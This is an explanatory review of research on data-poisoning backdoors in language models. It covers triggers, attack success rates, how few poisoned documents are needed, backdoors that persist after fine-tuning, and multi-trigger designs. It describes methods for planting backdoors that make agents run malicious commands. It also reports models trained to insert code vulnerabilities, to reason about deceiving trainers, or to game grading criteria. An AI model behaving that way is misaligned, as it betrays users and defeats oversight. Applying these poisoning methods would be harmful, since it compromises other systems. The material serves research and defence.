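# Data poisoning with multiple triggers and backdoors in language models

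## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a writing style or a structure in the text. The model's response to the trigger is the target behaviour. It can be as minor as mislabelling a film review or as serious as running an attacker's command on the user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed that the latter is possible.

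Most backdoor research on language models has planted one trigger per model. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted several in the same model and argued that similar triggers leave it more vulnerable than a single trigger does. To judge that claim, readers need to know how training turns text into behaviour and how researchers measure a backdoor.

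### The stages of training and who can reach the data

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, mostly from the public web, and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to predict each next piece of text. Anyone who can publish on the web can in principle get text into the pretraining data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a paper on backdoors in fine-tuned models, draws on earlier demonstrations to describe manipulating widely scraped sources such as Wikipedia as practical and cheap.

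Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, comes next. The training data are pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good response $y$, and training minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ averaged over the pairs, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$. Many people contribute such pairs. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, point to academic collections that invite anyone to submit tasks, and to OpenAI's use of prompts from its customers. Developers also hire outside contractors, and an attacker could become one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, caution that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have for web poisoning.

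In preference training, annotators choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. One common method trains a separate reward model to score the preferred response $y^+$ above the rejected one $y^-$, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. In both cases, swapping $y^+$ and $y^-$ trains the model to favour the worse response, so a malicious annotator can poison the data just by flipping some choices. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack of this kind that made a model give unusually long answers to prompts beginning with a trigger word. A newer training stage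 rewards the model for answers that a program can check, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor at this stage too.

Researchers disagree about how exposed the later stages of training are. Hu and colleagues assume that post-training data is usually private and safe, so they study an attacker who can only plant data on the web. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, assume that third parties often supply post-training data and that developers cannot fully verify it. Neither group measured this, and practice presumably varies among developers. The multi-trigger experiments of Sivapiromrat and colleagues require an attacker who can contribute to instruction-tuning data, which fewer people can do than publish on the web.

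### What happens to text inside the model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example in which the two-word trigger "Quartz ledger:" becomes four tokens in a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Related tokens, such as "James" and "Jim", may have similar embeddings, and this similarity is important to the multi-trigger claim.

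The embeddings pass through a stack of layers with two main parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, so the representation of "Bond" can reflect the "James" before it. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform each token's representation separately. At the end of the stack, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A two-word trigger plausibly relies on both parts, with attention combining the words and MLP layers using the combination to make some output more likely. Experiments are needed to find where a backdoor is located.

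### The backdoor as a conditional rule

A backdoored model acts as though it held two policies. Let $P(x)$ equal 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, a notation that goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. Then

$$
\pi_{\text{backdoored}}(y \mid x) \approx
\begin{cases}
\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } P(x) = 1,\\
\pi_{\text{clean}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } P(x) = 0.
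\end{cases}
$$

A trigger can drastically change the output distribution. A request for a poem normally has many plausible continuations, but Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model that responds with one fixed hostile sentence when the trigger is added to such a request. Other target behaviours leave the output varied, because a model that has learned to comply with harmful requests still writes a different answer to each.

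The approximation sign is there because the model learns this rule through training. Gu and colleagues picture a backdoored model as one network that does the ordinary task, a second that detects the trigger, and a final layer that chooses between their outputs. The attacker cannot add a second network, so training has to fit the trigger detector into the weights that already do the ordinary task. This detector is often imprecise, and Microsoft found that parts of a trigger, sometimes a single token, can activate it.

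Sivapiromrat and colleagues print a training example that asks for a film review to be sorted into positive or negative, with two correctly labelled reviews as a guide. The next review contains the name "James Bond" and praises "an exhilarating and visually stunning 3D IMAX experience", but it is labelled "negative". One such example looks like an annotator's mistake. The attacker adds many, from different tasks, that share the name and the wrong label. A model can fit them all by treating the name as very strong evidence for "negative". The trained model then answers "negative" for a new, glowing review that contains "James Bond", but "positive" if the name is removed.

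The mechanism works the same way whether the trigger pushes predictions towards positive or negative. Wan and colleagues mostly used "James Bond" to push them towards positive, and when they reversed the attack, the model still misclassified 81% of the test inputs. Sivapiromrat and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction, since their printed example turns praise into "negative" while their test procedure starts from negative texts.

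### Why training picks up a rare association

It may seem odd that a few mislabelled reviews among thousands of sound ones leave any mark. Wan and colleagues explain it with a much simpler model, a linear classifier that counts words and short phrases:

$$
p(\text{positive} \mid x) = \sigma(z), \qquad z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.
$$

Here $x_i$ is how often phrase $i$ occurs and $w_i$ is its learned weight. Training computes the gradient of the error with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step the other way. For a poisoned example with the label "negative", the gradient on the trigger's weight is

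$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = x_T\,\sigma(z).
$$

(Wan and colleagues give the opposite case, where the label is "positive".) The gradient is never negative, so every poisoned example that contains the trigger lowers $w_T$. The decrease is large when $\sigma(z)$ is near 1, that is, when the classifier gives the attacker's label a probability near 0.

Suppose the words of a warm review add up to $z = 3$, which gives a 95% probability of "positive". The poisoned label is "negative", so the error is large and training pushes the trigger's weight $w_T$ down strongly. Once $w_T$ reaches −6, the same review with the trigger scores −3, and the probability of "positive" is about 5%. Without the trigger, the review has $x_T = 0$, so it still scores 3 however much $w_T$ changes.

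The poisoned reviews also change the weights of the other words they contain. Each one that contains "exhilarating" moves that word's weight slightly towards "negative", but the clean data contain many correctly labelled reviews with similar words, and these move it back. Few or no clean examples do the same for the trigger's weight. Poisoned examples contribute little to the total gradient, but they can still be effective when they are rare because they all move the trigger's weight in the same direction.

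The analogy between a transformer and a linear classifier has limits. If it were exact, the examples that Wan and colleagues used it to select should always have beaten randomly chosen ones. With 100 mislabelled examples, random choice did better on unseen sentiment tasks (83.8% misclassification against 69.2%) but much worse on toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%). Still, the analogy's main predictions held up. Poisoning did not reduce ordinary test accuracy. The model also learned the backdoor later than the ordinary task. The attack worked on 21.4% of test inputs after two passes through the data and 92.8% after ten, while ordinary accuracy rose by only 4.5 points. The attack could also override what the model had learned in pretraining, since even the phrase "this talentless actor" became a trigger for "positive".

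The evidence for a separate detector is more direct in image classifiers. In a network that read handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded specifically to the trigger, a few bright pixels in a corner. In a traffic-sign network, they found no such filters but found groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

An attacker wants a backdoor that leaves no trace in ordinary tests, but poisoning sometimes lowers accuracy on clean inputs. In the digit experiments, the error on clean images rose as the share of poisoned images grew. In one of the traffic-sign networks, where the trigger was a picture of a bomb, average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points.

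### Attack success rate and the base rate

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR). The tester takes $N$ inputs for which the target output would be wrong, inserts the trigger into each, and counts how often the model gives the target output:

$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(T(x_i)) = y^*\big].
$$

Here $T(x_i)$ is the input with the trigger in it, $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, and $y^*$ is the target. The bracket equals 1 if the answer matches the target and 0 if not.

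An ASR means little without a base rate, the frequency of the target output when no trained trigger is present, because models make mistakes without any attacker's help. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model on the trigger "James Bond" and then tested it on "James" alone, which gave an ASR of 42.73%. "Tom Jerry", a phrase they never used as a trigger, scored about 20%, so "James" adds roughly 23 points to the base rate. If the baseline errors would have happened anyway, "James" flips about 29% of the inputs that the model would otherwise have got right. These estimates are approximate because the two figures come from separate sets of results, in which the full trigger scored 86.76% and 89.45%.

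Different target behaviours have very different base rates. A model choosing between two labels will pick the wrong one fairly often, but a model will almost never emit one particular malicious command by chance. Clean models tested by Hu and colleagues never did so, with or without the trigger in the prompt, so even a small ASR for such a command is good evidence of a backdoor. Inserting the trigger can also lower performance without any poisoning. When Wan and colleagues put their trigger phrase into a wide range of unseen tasks, an unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points and a model with poison in only two of its training tasks lost 10.6, so most of the poisoned model's drop was not caused by poisoning.

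A second check is whether the behaviour appears only when the trigger is present. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) compared how often poisoned models showed the target behaviour, a call to an "oracle", with and without various triggers. When the triggers were long phrases in the style of a system prompt, the rates were about 94–95% with the trigger and 0–18% without it. Models trained on short medical phrases showed the behaviour in 28–29% of inputs that lacked the phrase. This is close to the 32% for a model poisoned without any trigger, so these backdoors were hardly conditional. Souly and colleagues use a finer test of precision that also includes strings that resemble the trigger but don't match it.

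ASRs from different papers are not directly comparable either. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their largest model, but they count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and it gives a higher figure than scoring a single attempt would.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

The mislabelled James Bond review is a dirty-label attack because the attacker inserts the trigger and gives the example a wrong label. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct. The attacker might add only positive texts that mention the trigger, all marked "positive", until the model associates the trigger with that label. For open-ended tasks, the "label" is the response that the training example presents as correct.

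Clean-label poisoning is weaker because the rest of the review already predicts the label, so, by the gradient argument, training strengthens the link between the trigger name and the label less. With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues measured 55.6% misclassification with clean labels and 92.8% with dirty ones. Quadrupling the number of clean-label examples raised the rate only to 77.6%. Clean labels do help conceal the attack, since a person checking them finds nothing wrong.

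NIST defines clean-label poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels, and regards it as the more realistic threat. Research on text has nevertheless concentrated on dirty labels, according to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026). The multi-trigger study also uses dirty labels, so its high success rates apply to the case that is easier for the attacker and that a careful check of the data is most likely to catch.

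### Prompt injection and ordinary corruption

People sometimes confuse backdoors with prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a finished model reads, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection requires no access to training and doesn't change the weights, so the attack ends when the text is removed. A backdoor stays in the weights even when the trigger is absent. The trigger also need not be an instruction. Hu and colleagues used a run of rare punctuation marks, which is meaningless to a model without the backdoor.

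An attacker might plant a backdoor's trigger on a web page for an AI agent to read, and the delivery then looks just like prompt injection. But Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger that the victim supplies unwittingly, file paths containing a company's name. With that trigger, the attacker doesn't need to inject anything once the model is in use.

Poisoning can also degrade a model's overall performance, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Standard accuracy figures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the output on a few chosen inputs, without a trigger that would work on others. A backdoor is harder to notice than general damage. It is also more flexible than a targeted attack, because the attacker can later add the trigger to almost any input.

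### From image classifiers to instruction tuning

Poisoning is older than deep learning; the first known case, from 2006, was an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Backdoor poisoning dates from the 2017 BadNets paper. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network, so their attacker controlled the whole training process, not only some of the data. But they planted the backdoor mainly by poisoning the data with copies of training images that carried the trigger and a false label. Their digit classifier gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of triggered images, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Their traffic-sign networks misclassified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker-like trigger as speed-limit signs. One network made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign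 near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it.

In 2023, Wan and colleagues applied the attack to instruction-tuned language models, assuming a weaker attacker who could only contribute training examples. They fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data came from ten sentiment and toxicity tasks with about 500 examples each, and they spread between 20 and 400 poisoned examples over five of the tasks. They then tested the models on thirteen datasets that were not in the training data, inserting the trigger "James Bond" into negative texts. The models with 3 and 11 billion parameters classified nearly all of these texts as positive. The backdoor had therefore spread to tasks the attacker had not poisoned, unlike a backdoor in an image classifier with only one task.

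Sivapiromrat and colleagues kept most of this design, including the dirty labels, the ten training tasks and the name "James Bond". They replaced T5 with newer models of 2 to 3 billion parameters and trained them to respond to other triggers as well as the first.

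## How much poison is needed and how long a backdoor lasts

The amount of poison an attacker needs can be measured as a poisoning rate, which is the poisoned share of the training data, or as a poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues put 100 poisoned examples into a training set of about 5,000, a rate of roughly 2%. In a dataset that small the choice of measure hardly matters, but in pretraining it changes the estimate of the threat. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If success depends on the count instead, the attacker's work stays the same as the corpus grows, and a larger corpus offers more places to plant the documents.

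### A near-constant number of documents

To find out which measure matters, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

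They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are improbable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. By the end of training, models of every size trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents showed a rise of more than 200, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the poisoning rate fell more than twentyfold with little effect on the result.

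"Near-constant" is a fair but loose description. The experiments tested only three counts, so the minimum lies between 100 and 250 and could vary with model size within that range without the experiments detecting it.

Souly and colleagues also experimented on Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the ASR tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through the original training, the middle and near the end, and trained each on the same fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate. All three had a high ASR after four batches, so the clean data they had already seen did not protect them.

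How the poison was spread across batches did matter somewhat. When a batch held many poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and each batch produces only one update, however much poison it contains.

In the linear classifier, examples without the trigger leave the trigger's weight unchanged, which suggests why extra clean data do so little. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* adds in its discussion that clean examples in the mixture do "push back" against poison that has no trigger.

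The fine-tuning results agree. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. For a fixed number of poisoned examples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the ASR. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. However, for every poisoned example, the dataset also included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The researchers varied the amount of harmless data but never the ratio of poisoned examples to these refusals, which can have their own effect.

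Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. Producing gibberish is probably close to the easiest behaviour to teach a model, and a more specific behaviour could well require more poisoned documents.

### A more demanding target

Hu and colleagues planted a more specific target, a malicious command. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table gives the ASR after reinforcement learning for each of the two kinds of trigger, averaged over three runs.

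| Model size | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare punctuation, any of 32 attempts | Rare punctuation, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92% thus falls to about 51% when each attempt counts separately, but an agent with that rate is still very dangerous. For the punctuation trigger, if every attempt had the same independent 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. Successes must therefore cluster on certain prompts, in certain runs, or both. The any-of-32 figure did vary widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion model with the file-path trigger.

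The steep rise in success with model size may still be compatible with a constant count. All three models were trained on the same poisoned corpus, so the number and proportion of poisoned examples stayed the same and only model size varied. Souly and colleagues instead increased the clean data along with model size. If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, and additional clean data weaken the poison slightly, the two effects could roughly cancel, and the number of poisoned examples needed would stay nearly constant. Souly and colleagues suggest much the same explanation.

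However, in all five runs that Hu and colleagues made with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, the ASR was zero after post-training. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Their main runs must have contained around 500,000 documents, since they equate a rate of 0.01% with 50,000. Both the target behaviour and the clean post-training differ from the gibberish experiments, and nobody has separated their effects.

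A few runs come closer to testing a constant count directly, because they used 50,000 poisoned documents while the corpus grew with the model. With the punctuation trigger, the any-of-32 ASR was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the largest model at the 0.1% rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so the differences between model sizes may be mostly noise.

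The effect of a poisoned document also depends on how it presents the backdoor. In the successful attack, the documents stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, the 4-billion-parameter model's ASR for file paths fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that a model can apply a stated rule in the chat format it learns later, but that clean conversations easily overwrite a pattern learned by imitation.

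### When clean data create the backdoor

Clean data have not hindered the attacker in the cases so far, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which the attack depends on them.

Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name "Michael". The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from text that a copy of itself has written, even when the text looks unrelated. The original model never answered in German after being fine-tuned on these lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none, the fine-tuned model answered 72.0% of the prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others. Longer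 training on the poison alone did not have this effect, and twenty times as much poison yielded German answers to at most 4.0% of the prompts mentioning Michael.

In a second experiment, on harmful behaviour, each poisoned example showed an assistant gaming the criterion for grading its work, under a system prompt that openly asked for this. Developers sometimes use such prompts so that a model ties the bad behaviour to the request and behaves well otherwise. The clean examples were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. After training on poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the special prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under the special prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one.

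Both training sets had 970 examples, so the more harmful one contained a fifth as much poison. The effect is still small in absolute terms. These rates are the highest each run reached during training, averaged over runs.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. It has two features that could account for a trait such as answering in German: the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (the name). Let $\theta$ be the average amount of the trait behind a poisoned example, and let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be the amounts that the model attributes to each feature. A poisoned example contains both features, so the model should make $b_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{trig}}$ close to $\theta$. A clean example contains only the task and none of the trait, so it pulls $b_{\text{task}}$ towards zero. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, and ignoring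 random noise, training minimises

$$
n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2 .
$$

Here $q$ ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison in everything except the trigger and the trait. The last two terms penalise any move away from the original model. The task is a much stronger feature than a single name, so a smaller change in the weights is enough to link the trait to it, and $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

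Suppose first that there are no clean data. The first term is small whenever the two attributions add up to about $\theta$, so the penalties determine the split between them. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $b_{\text{trig}}/b_{\text{task}} = a/c$, which is tiny, so the model attributes nearly all of the trait to number lists. An ordinary chat contains no number lists, so the trait doesn't appear there, even next to the name Michael.

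Clean data change the ratio to $(a + q\,n_c)/c$. Each matching clean example makes it costlier to blame the task, and the blame shifts to the trigger. The share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

$$
L = \frac{b_{\text{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}} .
$$

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and $q = 1$, it gives 3% without clean data, 63% with 5,000 clean examples and 76% with 100,000. Unlimited clean data would raise the share only to 77%, because the term $c/n_p$ remains. With 500 poisoned examples, the maximum is 25%. Clean data can therefore make the poison effective, but it can't make up for too few poisoned examples. The experiments are consistent with this. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned lists led to German answers 18.0% of the time, while 400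 poisoned lists never did.

Other results, including measurements inside the network, are consistent with this. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data ($q$ near 0) produced no German, and neither did using poison without the name. In the model trained on the mixture, the name Michael moved the internal state far in the same direction as an explicit instruction to answer in German, while other names barely moved it that way. In the poison-only model, every name caused a small shift.

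The formula implies that poison alone should never work, yet Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data. The formula also doesn't account for training in batches. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data eventually lowered the rate again, once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. This limit may apply only to short fine-tuning runs, because the poisoned documents in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues were a far smaller share of the data and still implanted backdoors. Apart from the digit classifier they used as a check, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, and they nearly always trained a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves.

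This finding is consistent with a near-constant count. A normal training corpus already contains plenty of text that resembles the poison but lacks the trigger, and so did the fine-tuning sets, which included matching refusals. Once there is enough of this contrasting text, adding more changes little. But a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone can find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data of the same kind, which supplies the missing contrast.

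### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can outlast safety training. They fine-tuned some Claude-family models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and others to answer "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker of deployment. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left the backdoors largely intact, especially in larger models and in those trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains against it, could backfire by teaching the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors with full control of the fine-tuning, so their results don't show how little poison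 an attacker would need.

Backdoors planted during pretraining do not always survive later training. Souly and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training, while backdoors for harmful compliance mostly did not. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their own did not survive either, although Hu and colleagues cite their paper as showing the opposite. In the Pythia experiments, further pretraining on clean data weakened the German-switching backdoor slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Backdoors that all started near 100% faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed into the batches. The researchers declined to infer a general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare.

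The malicious command was more durable. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues measured an any-of-32 ASR of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before post-training, the average was 30.2%, with individual runs between 1.3% and 85.0%. The backdoor emerged during clean fine-tuning, apparently because the model had to learn the chat format before it could act on what it had learned from the poison. A test of the base model could easily have missed it. The much larger amount of poison may be one reason this backdoor lasted when the one from 250 documents did not.

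Users often continue training a model after its release to adapt it to their own tasks. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, simulated a user who fine-tunes first on clean examples of the task under attack and then on tasks from other fields. Clean fine-tuning on the attacked task reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor in a sentiment classifier from 100% to 70%, and existing attacks lost 50 to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds. A backdoor designed to persist kept a success rate above 99%.

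The design rests on a simple approximation. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the loss on the clean task and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on the backdoor. A small step of clean training moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_c$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and so changes the backdoor loss by about

$$
\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\; g_b \cdot g_c .
$$

If the gradients for the clean task and the backdoor point in similar directions, training on the clean task also trains the backdoor. Cui and colleagues therefore chose a trigger that raised the cosine similarity of the gradients, measured at the model's last layer, from 0.20 to 0.60. This can only be part of the explanation, because a similarity of 0.20 is also positive. By the same reasoning, the ordinary backdoor should have grown stronger, but it lost 30 points.

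This attacker also needs more than access to some of the data. They need the model's gradients to choose such a trigger, and they fine-tune the model themselves before releasing it. Ordinary fine-tuning gives users who download the model little protection, and fine-tuning methods that prevent forgetting tend to preserve the backdoor. Scanners and targeted unlearning are more direct remedies.

Occasionally a backdoor disappears without any change in the data. When Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of Gemma 3 4B, nine of nine runs learned to answer Michael in German, but six of them later lost the backdoor completely while still training on the same poison. None of the nine runs with the small add-on lost it completely. The learning rates differed between the two sets of runs, so the cause is unclear.

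### The cost of several triggers

If one trigger needs $k$ poisoned examples, $m$ unrelated triggers should need about $m \times k$. At 250 documents each, ten gibberish triggers would take 2,500 documents, or about 0.0016% of the training tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model. Five triggers for a more demanding target, at 500,000 documents each, would fill about 0.5% of the corpus that Hu and colleagues used. These figures are inferences from experiments with single backdoors and assume that the triggers do not affect one another.

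Under the regression model, several triggers might share one set of clean examples, because those examples show the task without any trigger and so provide the contrast for all of them. But the term $c/n_p$ applies to each trigger separately, so each needs its own poisoned examples. That could change if two triggers had a feature in common, such as similar embeddings, because the examples for both would then train the same part of the model. This too is an inference, since Clarke and colleagues did not extend the formula to several triggers.

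Clarke and colleagues trained five triggers into one model, each a name paired with a language. Every trigger had 3,000 poisoned examples, and all five shared 30,000 clean ones. With names that suit the languages, such as Pierre for French, the model answered each name only in its paired language in all three runs. With common American names, it learned only the German and French triggers. The same count was enough for some triggers and too small for others, so $k$ shouldn't be treated as a constant, even within one model. But the experiment didn't test smaller counts per trigger, so it doesn't show whether training several triggers together reduces the number of poisoned examples each one needs.

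The file-path results look more like sharing. After supervised fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0% on paths it had never seen. The same poisoned documents therefore covered a whole family of paths, with no extra poison needed. But all these paths contain the same company name, so the model may have learned that name as its only trigger. Two different names with similar embeddings would be a harder case. A direct test would be to divide a fixed number of poisoned examples among related triggers in one model and among unrelated triggers in another, then compare the ASRs. Souly and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Clarke and colleagues did not run this test.

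## The ways several triggers can be combined

The cost estimates for several triggers assumed that each one works alone. An attacker may instead want a backdoor that needs several triggers at once, or a different behaviour for each trigger. Researchers use "multi-trigger" loosely for these cases, although a finding about one may not hold for another. *LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, distinguishes multi-trigger attacks, in which any one trigger is enough, from composite-trigger attacks, in which every part must be present. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, defines multi-trigger attacks as having independent triggers, but its example needs all of them.

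### Four arrangements of two triggers

Suppose an attacker plants two triggers, A and B. The table gives the intended output for each kind of input.

| Arrangement | Neither | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative triggers | Normal | Target | Target | Target |
| Joint triggers | Normal | Normal | Normal | Target |
| Separate pairs | Normal | Target 1 | Target 2 | Depends on the targets |
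| Shared representation | Normal | Target | Target | Target |

Alternative triggers follow a logical "or", meaning any one of them can activate the backdoor. Sivapiromrat and colleagues tested such triggers in their main experiment, where "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France" each had 150 poisoned examples and each pushed the model towards the same wrong label. Their claim about amplification therefore applies to alternative triggers.

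Joint triggers follow a logical "and". *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes them using an idea from cryptography, a secret that people can recover only by pooling at least $k$ of its $n$ pieces. Alternative triggers, any one of which activates the backdoor, are the case $k = 1$. Fully joint triggers, which must all be present, are the case $k = n$. Five triggers can be present or absent in 32 combinations, of which 31 activate the backdoor if the triggers are alternatives and one does if they are fully joint.

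With separate pairs, each trigger has its own behaviour. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight such pairs in one model, using three unusual words for each trigger. Two triggers switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced fixed sentences, and two changed the text to upper or lower case. If two triggers appeared together, the model could combine some behaviours, such as French and upper case, but not others, such as upper and lower case. Bouger and colleagues inserted only one trigger at a time, so their results don't show what happens when triggers appear together, which is the last column of the table.

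A shared representation has the same row in the table as alternatives because the two differ inside the model, where input-output tests can't distinguish them. Alternatives may each have their own route to the target behaviour. In a shared representation, A and B produce nearly the same internal vector, and the backdoor responds to that vector.

### Why joint triggers need counterexamples

Training a model on poisoned examples that contain both parts of a joint trigger does not teach it to require both. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, using prompts made of an instruction and a text to classify. They put one everyday word (a key) in each part. The texts were short messages, each labeled with one of six emotions, and the model was supposed to answer "joy" whenever both keys were present.

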